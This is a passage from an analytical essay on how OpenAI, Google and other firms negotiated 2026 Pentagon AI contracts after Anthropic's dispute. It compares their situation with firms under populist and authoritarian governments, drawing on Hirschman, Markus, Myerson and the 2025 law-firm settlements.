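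OpenAI's users and staff made the deal less rewarding. Some users switched to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store charts for the first time. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the contract's extra protections "window dressing". The open letter grew to nearly 900 signatures, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, left over the dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of rival companies also signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

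On March 2, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance to its agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported a memo in which Altman said the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the first deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The timing suggests that public pressure had some effect, although OpenAI said the Pentagon already shared its aim. In the formula, the backlash reduced b. It got OpenAI better terms within three days, but OpenAI kept the contract.

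### Google and the eight agreements

Google signed two months later. Its deal, which became public on April 28, lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). Under contract wording reported by The Information, a technology news site, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" (quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*). Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

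If that report is accurate, the limits are weak. In contracts, "should" usually states an expectation and "shall" an obligation. The phrase about human oversight comes at the end of the sentence, so a lawyer could argue that it applies to surveillance as well as weapons, and that mass surveillance with proper oversight is acceptable. A lab that has to adjust its filters at a customer's request cannot use them to enforce a limit against that customer. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

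Google did turn down some military work. In February it left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But leaving a contest is much easier than refusing contract terms, because other firms enter and the government has little reason to punish one that stays out.

The exclusion model would predict the difference between OpenAI's terms and Google's. OpenAI negotiated when the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude, and says it kept full control of its safeguards. By late April the Pentagon had OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by Google would have done less damage. But Google may simply have wanted less control. It told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could point out that it was not the only company to accept the terms, and that refusing them could bring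 legal and business risks. Customers in the exclusion model sign for much the same reasons.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight, while the German broadcaster DW counted seven, without Oracle. The companies are not interchangeable. Some mainly supply chips and cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth (2026).

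The Pentagon says it wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on any one of them, which is ordinary good purchasing. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Both motives could be real. Either way, each capable supplier that signs weakens a joint refusal, because the Pentagon can more easily get what the others withhold.

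### Did OpenAI undercut Anthropic?

Critics say OpenAI accepted weaker limits than Anthropic had held out for and made Anthropic easier to punish. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the AI companies could have stood together but let the administration "play them off against one another". OpenAI replies that it secured the same limits, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring, and enforced them better. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract, so outsiders can check some of this.

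| Lab | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as it sought them | No mass surveillance of Americans | No use in weapons that can decide to strike without direct human oversight | A usage policy, and restrictions trained into Claude |
| OpenAI, as published after March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
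| Google, as reported | "Should not" be used for mass domestic surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must adjust them on request |
| xAI, as reported | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Not reported |

The surveillance terms in the first version support the critics. They barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in a clause tied to existing law. The government can already lawfully buy the records Amodei worried about, and it is unclear whether a purchased location record counts as private information. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, admitted during the session on X that the company could not stop an agency from buying such data.

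The revision closes much of that gap. It bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it isn't restricted to "mass" surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the revision a significant improvement.

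The new clauses still have two weaknesses. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may let the Pentagon collect information about Americans while looking for something else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow this. The first clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could read as banning only what the law already forbids. The second clause gives better protection because it explicitly records the Pentagon's understanding that the limit covers purchased data.

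OpenAI also says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA cannot use its services without a new agreement. That restriction would matter a great deal, but OpenAI says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" it, and the clauses the company quoted do not include it.

The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of law or policy. Warren's letter, citing the Congressional Research Service, notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a vaguer standard than human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Based on the published text, the Pentagon therefore largely decides when OpenAI's weapons limit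 applies.

OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. Its best evidence is a sentence that cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but that sentence is about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control has no date, and Bullock read the published language as not binding the Pentagon to its present policy forever. He thought the contract's references to surveillance law were firmer.

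OpenAI relies more on engineering than on wording. It says it will run its models only in the cloud, and that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on devices in the field, such as the computer inside a drone. Cloud deployment rules out some weapons, particularly those that have to work without a radio link. But software in a data center could in principle choose targets and send them to weapons elsewhere, so the restriction makes the forbidden use harder but not impossible. OpenAI also says it will run classifiers, programs that check each request and refuse those that would cross its limits, and have its own security-cleared engineers involved.

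If these safeguards work, OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic to enforce its limits, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Mulligan argued that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had expected too much from contract wording, because the Pentagon would always interpret the terms. Both are parties to the dispute, but they have a point. A clause that a lab cannot check is a weak safeguard, and Google's appears to be one.

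The safeguards appear in OpenAI's description of the agreement but not in the contract language it published. OpenAI says government rules bar it from publishing the whole contract. Bullock said nobody could judge how strong the limits were without reading all of it. The published text, as revised, supports OpenAI's claim fairly well on surveillance but does not support it on weapons.

OpenAI's account also raises the question of why the Pentagon would accept its classifiers. Hegseth had refused to give any vendor a veto over operations, and a classifier that can refuse a request during an operation is closer to a veto than a usage policy is. The D.C. Circuit later counted the restrictions trained into Claude against Anthropic. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, was in a hurry to replace Claude, or expected the classifiers to make little difference. If it did give OpenAI safeguards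 it had denied to Anthropic, it was offering different terms to different labs, as the successful seller does in Segal and Whinston's analysis. That would also make its claim that Anthropic's conditions were a security danger harder to believe.

The charge that OpenAI made Anthropic easier to punish does not depend on the wording. Trump's order came before OpenAI announced its deal, but the Pentagon had been pressing OpenAI for days to reach one and could reasonably expect it to agree. If both OpenAI and Google had refused to sign, the Pentagon would have had only Grok to replace Claude. It might have gone ahead anyway, since it gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

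OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Equal terms would have removed much of the Pentagon's ability to divide the labs. But OpenAI gave up little by asking, and Google's reported terms suggest that the Pentagon did not apply OpenAI's terms to everyone. In the two-lab game, B helps A by challenging the government and accepting the loss. For OpenAI, that would have meant refusing to sign its contract until the Pentagon dropped its threat to Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor any other lab publicly set that condition.

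It is also uncertain whether OpenAI can keep its terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's contract language was the same on May 1 as on February 28, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it did not offer Anthropic. When OpenAI first signed, the Pentagon had no good replacement for Claude. At the next renewal, the Pentagon will have seven other suppliers on its classified networks, so OpenAI will have much less bargaining power if the Pentagon asks for looser terms.

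## Exit, voice and loyalty: firms under populist and authoritarian governments

Companies in Russia, Ukraine, Hungary and Poland have long dealt with officials who can reward one firm and ruin another. Some lost everything, some kept their property after a public fight, and others made private deals. Researchers who compare them often start from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty was the attachment that made some people stay and complain when they could have left. Researchers who apply the idea to firms mostly use "loyalty" to mean staying and going along.

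Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad public school move their children to a private one, the school loses its most persistent critics, and its managers may be glad to see them go. Similarly, if the labs that most dislike the "all lawful uses" clause quietly stop selling to the Pentagon, the remaining suppliers could be the labs least likely to object to the next demand. But people can also protest as they leave, as journalists did when they handed in their Pentagon badges in October 2025.

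### Five responses

Feldmann and Morgan (2022), in *Business elites and populism*, adapted Hirschman's categories to firms facing right-wing populists, politicians who claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Such politicians put business in an awkward position because they may cut its taxes while attacking it in speeches and restricting its trade. Feldmann and Morgan distinguish five responses: exit, soft voice, loud voice, implicit loyalty and explicit loyalty.

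Exit suits firms that can move cheaply. EuropeNow's *Business and Populism in Europe (and Beyond)* explains that banks can leave more easily than carmakers because they have less money sunk in one place, and that small firms that depend on a local market usually cannot leave at all. A firm can also threaten to leave, partly to draw its home government into the dispute. Sometimes the government wants the firm gone. After the 2008 financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary blamed foreign banks, many of which had lent in foreign currencies, for the depth of the slump. The complaint had some basis, because such loans become harder to repay when the local currency falls. The government then used legislation to make the banks unprofitable, and many sold out to local owners over whom it had more control.

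Most firms prefer soft voice, which means lobbying out of public view. It works only if officials listen, and Sallai, Morgan and colleagues explain in *Social Challenges for Business in the Age of Populism* (2024) why populists often don't. Before the 2008 crisis, many governments put businesspeople on committees, hired them as advisers and settled technical questions with them while voters paid little attention. Populists describe these networks as the elite that ignores the people. Once in office, they tend to move decisions to a small circle around the leader, made up of people who owe their positions to the leader. The officials a firm has known for years may then no longer decide much. Anthropic may have had this problem, since Michael was still discussing contract language with Amodei after Hegseth had made the designations.

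Loud voice, or open opposition, is rare. According to EuropeNow, whether firms use it depends on how badly the government threatens them, how much they gain from its other policies, and how firmly the populists hold power. Opposing populists is least risky before they take office, but few firms see a reason to do so that early. German business associations are an exception. Many have opposed the far-right party Alternative for Germany because they remember how business helped the Nazis rise. In Switzerland, firms have campaigned successfully against populist referendums. According to an LSE blog article on business associations, their opposition does not stop populists from winning elections but can make it harder for them to govern.

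Open opposition can also backfire. Feldmann and Morgan write in the Marxist Sociology Blog that it may look self-serving and reinforce the image of business as an out-of-touch elite.

Implicit loyalty means keeping quiet and staying out of politics. Firms usually choose it when speaking out is too dangerous and leaving is impossible. It is the hardest response to interpret because frightened and contented firms behave the same way, as with the vendors Hegseth mentioned to Amodei.

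Explicit loyalty is public support. It comes from executives who believe in the cause, such as some British business leaders who campaigned for Brexit, and from owners whose property depends on the government's favor, such as the businesspeople whom Orbán promoted. EuropeNow adds that any firm that expects the government to last has a strategic reason to stay on good terms with it. In the two-lab game, a long contest was a reason to resist, because the bystander would enjoy its safety for longer. These claims are compatible because a lasting government can do more harm both to firms that stand by and to firms that resist, so a long contest is a reason to resist only if resistance works.

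A firm may not be free to stay neutral. Hartwell and Devinney (2022), in *The demands of populism on business*, use the term "corporate political obligations" for demands that a government imposes on firms regardless of what the firms want. A government may expect them to create jobs, promote its causes or display patriotism. Often it only expects them not to challenge it, and leaves them alone in return. Firms that comply may receive subsidies, while those that refuse may face harassment or nationalization.

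Ausserladscheider, Bair and colleagues (2024), in *Business and Populism*, review the book that grew out of Feldmann and Morgan's work and ask how freely firms choose among the five responses. A small firm that sells only at home cannot threaten to leave, so it may be too generous to call its silence a strategy. Feldmann and Morgan reply that a firm's size and market limit its response without fully determining it. Bair suspects that the typical response lies between soft voice and implicit loyalty. Another reviewer mentions a chapter in which firms that depended on trade did surprisingly little to stop American protectionism or Brexit, though both hurt them directly. The chapter suggests that the firms had trouble acting together, did not know how to lobby, or were complacent. Weingast's model would predict the trouble acting together.

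The typology sorts responses better than it predicts them. Firms have reason to speak out when the threat is severe and to keep quiet when the government is strong, and the firms in the most danger usually face both conditions. Firms also mix responses. Anthropic used soft voice when Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts, loud voice when Amodei published his refusal, and offered exit when he proposed helping the Pentagon move to another provider. OpenAI signed its contract but also criticized Anthropic's designation. Hirschman's unhappy customer can leave a shop without a penalty, but Anthropic could not stop supplying the Pentagon without one.

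### Yukos

In 2003 Yukos was a Russian oil giant with powerful allies at home and abroad. Its main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in Europe. He was funding liberal parties that opposed the Kremlin's party in parliament, and Yukos lobbyists had protected offshore tax loopholes and blocked a tax increase on natural resources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Government Will Not Take Over Economy, Putin Says*. President Vladimir Putin therefore had a political reason to act against Khodorkovsky, and he could plausibly accuse him of using his wealth to avoid the rules.

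In July, police arrested Platon Lebedev, the board chairman of Yukos's financial arm. On October 25 they arrested Khodorkovsky on charges of fraud, tax evasion and theft, as PONARS Eurasia's *The Yukos Affair* recounts. The Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, a lobby whose members accounted for more than half of the economy, appealed to Putin. He answered on television that there would be no "meetings or bargaining" over the work of law enforcement and that everyone should be equal before the law, regardless of wealth. He also promised that the case would not set a precedent. In The Moscow Times' *Putin Defends Attacks on Yukos*, the investment strategist Christopher Granville replied that prosecutors could charge millions of people with similar offenses from the 1990s. If he was right, equality before the law could not explain why they had picked Khodorkovsky.

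The lobby held an emergency meeting in a Moscow movie theater and worked on two strategies, one "confrontational" and one "nonconfrontational". Its vice president, Igor Yurgens, still hoped for dialogue, while Yevgeny Yasin, a former economics minister, wanted business and civil society to unite against the people behind the campaign. Because the lobby was working on both strategies, a member willing to fight if the others did could not have learned from the meeting whether they would.

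On October 30, prosecutors froze 44 percent of Yukos's shares. Three days after his television address, Putin met bankers from Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and other firms at the Kremlin. He told them that he was not nationalizing Yukos and that the case did not signal a change in his policies toward business, according to Time's *Down By Law*. Such assurances could have kept other firms from helping Yukos, as they can in the two-lab game. Yasin summed up the message differently, as "when we want to attack someone, we will do so". A firm had no selfish reason to help Yukos if it believed Putin, and could expect to suffer for trying if it agreed with Yasin. In December, Roman Abramovich abruptly called off a merger between his oil company, Sibneft, and Yukos. Euromoney's *Putin returns to state control to go forward* reported a widespread belief that the Kremlin had ordered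 it.

The business lobby wrote Putin three official letters and achieved nothing, but Khodorkovsky's other allies did more. *Secure Property as a Bottom-Up Process* (Markus 2012) describes how Russian campaigners organized televised protests and enlisted Amnesty International. Senator John McCain called for an investment blockade of Russia. Yukos filed for bankruptcy in the United States, and an American court ordered a ten-day delay in the sale of its most important asset, which led an international group of banks to cancel its financing for the state's purchase. The state still took Khodorkovsky's whole stake and put him in prison.

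Markus concludes that a firm is likely to lose a direct confrontation with the central executive, however strong its allies outside the state. Yukos is a single, extreme case, so it can't prove this. Khodorkovsky was funding the president's opponents, and a government will usually accept more harm to itself to remove a political rival than to win a dispute over contract terms. The American court and the banks made the seizure harder but did not prevent it.

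### Firms that kept their property

Other firms in Markus's study did better, mostly against weaker opponents. One was Oleyna, a vegetable oil factory in Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine. In 2006 Privat Group, a financial and industrial conglomerate, attacked the company to try to undo the legal sale of a 60 percent stake to an investor. The local prosecutor's office opened several investigations, including a criminal case against the chief executive. Some local newspapers speculated that the oil contained arsenic.

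Oleyna had borrowed from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments own. The bank's director for Ukraine appeared at the factory's press conference, and more than twenty articles followed in major newspapers. Employees and two-thirds of the minority shareholders signed a letter to the Ukrainian president. Oleyna hung banners on the playgrounds it had built for the city. The prosecutor's office then dropped the criminal case, and Privat Group lost interest.

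These allies made helping the raiders riskier for local politicians, who could now expect trouble from voters and probably from Kyiv. They did not have to defeat the officials in court. An executive at a Russian firm that advises companies on such attacks described a takeover as a business project with a budget. "Bribes can triple if officials are afraid" of public protests, he said, and a raider who exceeds his budget gives up.

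The table compares Yukos and Oleyna with three other firms. The information on VimpelCom, a Russian telephone company, and EkspoPul, a Russian lamp factory, comes from Markus. The information on TVN, a Polish broadcaster, comes from EuropeNow.

| Firm | Threat | Who helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos, 2003 | The president and national prosecutors pursued its main owner | A business lobby, campaigners, American politicians and a US court | The owner lost his stake and went to prison |
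| Oleyna, 2006 | A business group and local officials tried to reverse a share sale | The EBRD, employees and minority shareholders | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| VimpelCom, 2004 | Regulators canceled its licenses and sent it huge tax bills during a conflict with the communications minister | Its Norwegian investors, through Norway's prime minister | It got its licenses back, its tax bill fell tenfold and the minister lost his job |
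| EkspoPul, 2006 | City fire inspectors gave official cover for cutting off its electricity, to help a rival take control | More than a thousand workers who protested in the main square | Regional prosecutors intervened and the power came back |
| TVN, 2021 | Parliament passed a law that would have ended the channel in its existing form | Its American owner, which warned that it might leave | President Andrzej Duda vetoed the law |

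In the three cases from Markus that ended well, someone higher up could overrule or punish the attackers. Oleyna's workers wrote to the president of Ukraine, EkspoPul's petitioned Putin, and VimpelCom's investors worked through a foreign head of government. Yukos had nobody to appeal to, because the attack came from the top.

TVN is the exception, since it survived a law that the national government supported. Duda vetoed the law, even though he had first run for president as the governing party's candidate. The owner's warning may have swayed him, but the veto alone does not show that it did. Many foreign owners of Hungarian banks still sold. One difference is that Orbán faced fewer officials who could stop him. Kleinfeld (2023), in *How Does Business Fare Under Populism?*, notes that in 2014 his party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with 44 percent of the vote, which gave it enough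 seats to change the constitution.

### Surveys of Russian and Ukrainian firms

Researchers are more likely to hear about dramatic cases than ordinary ones, so Markus also surveyed 516 industrial firms in early 2007, 396 in Russia and 120 in Ukraine. The response rate was 47 percent, and almost all the respondents were top managers. They rated 11 kinds of threat to their firms' property, such as extortion by tax officials or an illegal takeover by another company, on a scale from 1 (no threat) to 4 (very high threat). Markus then compared firms with and without allies, adjusting for size, industry, region, type of owner and other factors.

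Markus counted a firm as having foreign allies if it had a foreign investor or lender, and local allies if its managers described its support for workers and the community as "very significant". Firms rated threats from officials about 0.28 points lower for each kind of ally they had. They rated threats from private raiders 0.46 points lower if they had foreign allies and 0.51 points lower if they had local ones, or about a full point lower if they had both. In Russia, which had fewer checks on the president than Ukraine, only foreign allies were clearly associated with lower ratings of threats from officials.

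Managers who thought voluntary payments to officials were effective felt no safer than other managers, and neither did owners who belonged to a political party. Markus suggests that officials were changing too fast for either to help. Firms that paid a large share of their region's taxes were no safer either, and in Ukraine they felt more threatened by officials, perhaps because a large tax bill shows there is money to take. This is a concern for any firm that relies on its value to the state for protection.

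Markus's interviews suggested that threatened firms go looking for allies, which would make allies seem less useful than they are. Safe firms may instead find it easier to attract allies, which would have the opposite effect, but the main results for Russia held after Markus adjusted for firms' financial health. A bigger problem is that only about 3 percent of the firms, roughly 16 to 20 companies, had a foreign investor or lender. The survey also measured how threatened managers felt rather than how often they lost property, and it could reach only firms that were still operating.

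The evidence on business associations is mixed. In Markus's survey, Russian firms that belonged to a national association felt no safer than others, while Ukrainian members felt safer from private raiders but not from officials. Pyle's *Organized Business, Political Competition, and Property Rights* used separate surveys of managers at Russian industrial firms and directors of business associations. It found that political competition and pressure from associations both help to limit the state's threats to firms' property. An earlier version, *Organized Business, Political Regimes and Property Rights across the Russian Federation*, reported that association membership was strongly related to a firm's ability to defend itself against the government. Dinissa Duvanova's book on associations in four post-communist countries also found that they help to protect firms from corrupt and intrusive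 regulators.

These findings may be more compatible than they appear. Markus asked about national associations. Putin's government had welcomed or supported Russia's, while Ukraine's had grown from below and had a poor relationship with the government. An association that needs the president's goodwill is badly placed to oppose the president, but it may still be useful against a city inspector. In the Ukrainian city of Vinnitsa, the mayor canceled the leases of 1,300 market stalls and pressed the sellers to move to a market run by a company connected to him. Thugs beat one seller who refused. The local small-business association, which had spent years building contacts at meetings in Kyiv, brought in journalists and a member of parliament who questioned the mayor for three hours. Markus does not report whether the sellers kept their stalls.

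### Populism and firms across countries

The delay before populism's economic harm appears helps explain why firms often wait too long to object. Kleinfeld cites a study by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch of populist leaders between 1900 and 2020. For about three years, economies under populists grew as fast as comparable economies without them, but after fifteen years their output per person was 10 percent lower. A firm that judges the government by its first few years in office may see little to complain about, and according to EuropeNow, speaking out is more dangerous once the harm becomes clear.

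Kleinfeld also examined Hungary, Brazil and India, whose leaders presented themselves as pro-business, and found that staying close to the ruling party gave firms no lasting protection. The leaders' priorities changed, and firms could not predict who would be in favor next. This fits Markus's finding about payments and party membership. However, Kleinfeld's evidence comes from case studies and may miss favored firms that prospered quietly.

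Foreign firms can respond before a dispute begins, by not investing. Jandhyala, Kunczer and Lindner (2026), in *Populism, regime characteristics, and MNC location choice*, studied 23,795 foreign investments that 5,187 firms made in 61 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared these with 86,492 investments that the same firms could have made but did not. A firm was 28 percent less likely to invest in a country with a highly populist government than in one with an average level of populism. The effect was smaller where the host government favored business or held views similar to those of the firm's home government, and it disappeared under the most business-friendly governments. It was larger where the host government strongly opposed immigration.

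The comparison suggests that governments lose investment by appearing hostile, though other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. It offers little evidence about firms already there, because a company that has built a factory has much more to lose by leaving than one still choosing where to build. The lost investment may also be too spread out to help any one target, since the government may not connect it with its treatment of the firm it punished.

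### What the public never sees

Foreign investors, local support, other firms and a higher official who can intervene all recur in the successful cases. But we know only about the cases that someone made public, so it is hard to say how much each factor matters.

Suppose a government threatens 100 firms. Sixty give in quietly, 20 have a patron who gets the threat dropped by calling the right official, and 20 fight in public, half of them successfully. Thirty firms escape, 20 of them without publicity. A newspaper reader would see only the 20 public disputes, and might conclude that firms that resist have an even chance and that publicity is the way to win. The numbers are invented, but the EBRD's director for Ukraine told Markus that the bank helps its clients through unofficial approaches as well as public support.

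Officials sometimes decide not to threaten a firm because they expect trouble. A fund manager at Fidelity told Markus that Russian companies liked to have the EBRD as a shareholder because it made them hard to "shake down", as every EU government might get involved. Newspapers wouldn't report a shakedown that never happened. Markus partly gets around this problem by surveying managers on how safe they feel, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

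Quiet deals distort the record in the other direction, because a firm that gives an official a share of the business and keeps operating may look like one that nobody threatened. AI labs' dealings with governments can also stay hidden. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest became public only through the press, and labs may have refused or accepted other requests that outsiders don't know about.

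### How far this applies to American labs

Most of the encouraging evidence concerns local officials and private raiders. Anthropic faced the secretary of defense, who had the president's support, so no higher official could call off the attack. In that respect its position was closer to Yukos's than to Oleyna's. But the government did not seize the company or arrest its chief executive, and Anthropic could sue in courts that have ruled against the administration. Research that Markus cites found that Russian firms could use courts effectively against private opponents but not against the state. An American judge, like the Polish president, can block a measure the government wants, at least for a while.

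Foreign patrons would be less useful to an American lab. Norway's prime minister could speak up for VimpelCom because Norwegian investors owned part of it. If a foreign government defended a lab that had refused to serve the American military, the Pentagon could treat that as further evidence that the lab was a security risk. Even in the Yukos case, Russia's foreign ministry called American protests "tactless and disrespectful". The nearest equivalent to Oleyna's bank would be a large American investor, but it may also do business with the government. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and they signed agreements with the Pentagon in May.

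Exit is also harder for a lab than for a bank. A lab can stop selling to the Pentagon, but moving its staff and data centers abroad would be slow and expensive, and the government could use export controls to stop it from taking its models. A threat to leave like the one TVN's owner made would probably not be believable.

Public support is easier to find, but it works differently for a lab than it did for Oleyna, whose employees and neighbors were voters that local politicians needed. A lab has relatively few employees, and many live in places where the president has little support to lose. They may have more influence over their employer than over the government. OpenAI changed its contract within three days of a backlash from staff and users, but Hegseth did not withdraw the designations despite Anthropic's popularity.

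Oleyna had supported the city and its workers for years before the attack. The editor of a Russian news agency that covers corporate raids told a business forum that managers must build good relations with their workers in advance, because workers who dislike their managers will not defend them. Some firms learn from attacks on others. After Ukraine's new government promised in 2004 to renationalize some companies, the industrialist Viktor Pinchuk launched large charity projects and sought foreign partners, and a rival, Rinat Akhmetov, soon set up a foundation. The AI labs had less than seven weeks between Hegseth's January memorandum and his ultimatum to Anthropic, and their most useful potential allies were rivals negotiating for the same contracts.

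## What a settlement buys

A firm without such allies may decide to settle, giving the government part of what it wants in exchange for a promise to be left alone. The firm can usually work out what it is giving up. The promise is harder to value, because the government can still carry out its threat and now knows that the firm would rather settle than fight.

### Pricing the next demand

Suppose a firm can pay 10 to end a government threat that would cost it 100 if carried out. It could instead go to court, which costs 15 in fees and lost business and has an 80 percent chance of stopping the penalty. Fighting therefore costs 15 + 0.2 × 100, or 35 on average, so paying looks much better.

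Now let d be the chance, in each later year, that the government comes back and demands another 10, and suppose the firm pays every time. With δ again standing for the weight on a loss one year ahead, settling costs

10(1 + dδ/(1 − δ)).

If δ is 0.9, settling costs 10 + 90d, which is cheaper than fighting only when d is below about 28 percent. If the government is certain to return every year, settling costs 100, as much as the penalty the firm settled to avoid.

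The result changes if the threat has an end date. For a firm that expects only three more years of the same president, the weights on those years add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44. Paying 10 now and 10 in each of those years costs about 34, slightly less than fighting. A firm can therefore have good reason to pay even when it expects the government to make further demands.

The case for settling depends on the demands staying the same size. A firm that pays 10 has shown it would rather lose 10 than fight in court, so the government might reasonably try 15 next. If each later demand is 15, the firm's total loss rises to about 47, and fighting at the start would have been better. Fighting has a similar weakness, though, because a government that loses in court can appeal or find another way to hurt the firm.

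### Why an unchecked ruler's promises are worth little

The firm's problem would disappear if something could hold the government to its word. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Myerson (2008) studied what happens when nothing can.

In Myerson's model, a ruler collects a country's revenue and has to defeat challengers who appear at random. He promises captains an income afterward if they fight for him. Suppose fighting costs a captain 10, the two sides are equally strong, a challenger appears every five years on average, and captains discount future income by 10 percent a year. By his formula, a captain will fight only for a promised income of at least 6 a year. That promise is worth 20 to a captain whose side has won, just enough to justify spending 10 for an even chance of getting it. Once the battle is over, though, the ruler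 would like to keep the money.

Myerson calls a ruler absolute if he deals with each captain separately and the captains cannot communicate with one another. When such a ruler cheats one captain, he loses only that captain's support, because the others do not find out. The captains can foresee this, so they will not believe a promise to keep paying a large force. Myerson proves that an absolute ruler would always do better if he could bind himself to pay more captains than they would otherwise believe he would pay.

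The ruler can solve the problem by gathering the captains in a court, where each learns how he treats the others. If he cheats one, they all stop trusting him, and he faces the next challenger alone. He therefore keeps his promises as long as ruling with loyal captains is worth more to him than keeping all the revenue until that challenger arrives. The court could bring him down, but he gains from creating it because it gives the captains reason to believe his promises.

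A threatened firm differs from a captain in the model, since a president seldom needs any one firm to stay in power. But the model still suggests that before settling, a firm should ask who would find out if the government broke its promise, and what they could do about it. A judge could enforce a written agreement, and other firms could stop cooperating if they had agreed to do so. If nobody could do anything, the government would keep its promise only as long as that suited it. A government that intended to keep its word would have some reason to let others hold it to its promise, since firms would offer more for a promise they believed.

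### Nine deals and four lawsuits

In the spring of 2025, Trump signed executive orders against large law firms that had represented or employed his opponents. WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Trump's 2016 campaign, and Jenner & Block had employed a member of Mueller's staff, according to Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025). Susman Godfrey had won $787 million from Fox News for its false claims about the 2020 election. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign. Trump signed another order against Paul, Weiss, a New York firm with close ties to Democrats, and a memorandum against Covington & Burling, which had represented the special counsel Jack Smith.

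The orders made much the same threats. They would suspend the lawyers' security clearances, bar them from federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). They would also make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure rule could hurt even a firm that did no government work, because many of its clients would be government contractors. Hegseth's ban on contractors using Claude put similar pressure on Anthropic's customers.

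In Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*, Justice Department lawyer Abhishek Kambli defends the orders by arguing that the firms were security risks and discriminated in hiring, and that courts cannot tell a president what to say or how to handle security clearances.

Paul Weiss settled within days, promising $40 million of free legal work, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight other firms settled before Trump had signed an order against them. Fortune (2025) reports that Jeremy London, who led Skadden, Arps, told colleagues the firm had learned an order was coming over its free legal work and diversity programs. Skadden, Milbank and Willkie Farr & Gallagher each pledged $100 million. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader followed in April, bringing the total to $940 million. *Trump's Campaign Against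 Big Law Isn't Over* (Brown, 2026) reports that the firms also agreed to change or drop diversity programs and to hire lawyers from across the political spectrum.

Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and each won a permanent injunction, which bars the government from enforcing the measures. Judges called the executive orders "an unprecedented attack" and "motivated by retaliatory intent", according to the ABA Journal. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals, but it reversed that decision the next day. The court heard the case on May 14 and had still not ruled in July. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if the reason was a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*.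 If the judges accept that argument, a president could again threaten to revoke clearances at any firm, whether it had settled or sued.

### What the two sides had promised

Nobody could enforce the deals. Brown describes them as unwritten. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organization of American lawyers, pointed out in a lawsuit that "the president can change his mind at any time". Veteran lawyers told Michigan Public (2025) that the deals did not appear legally valid.

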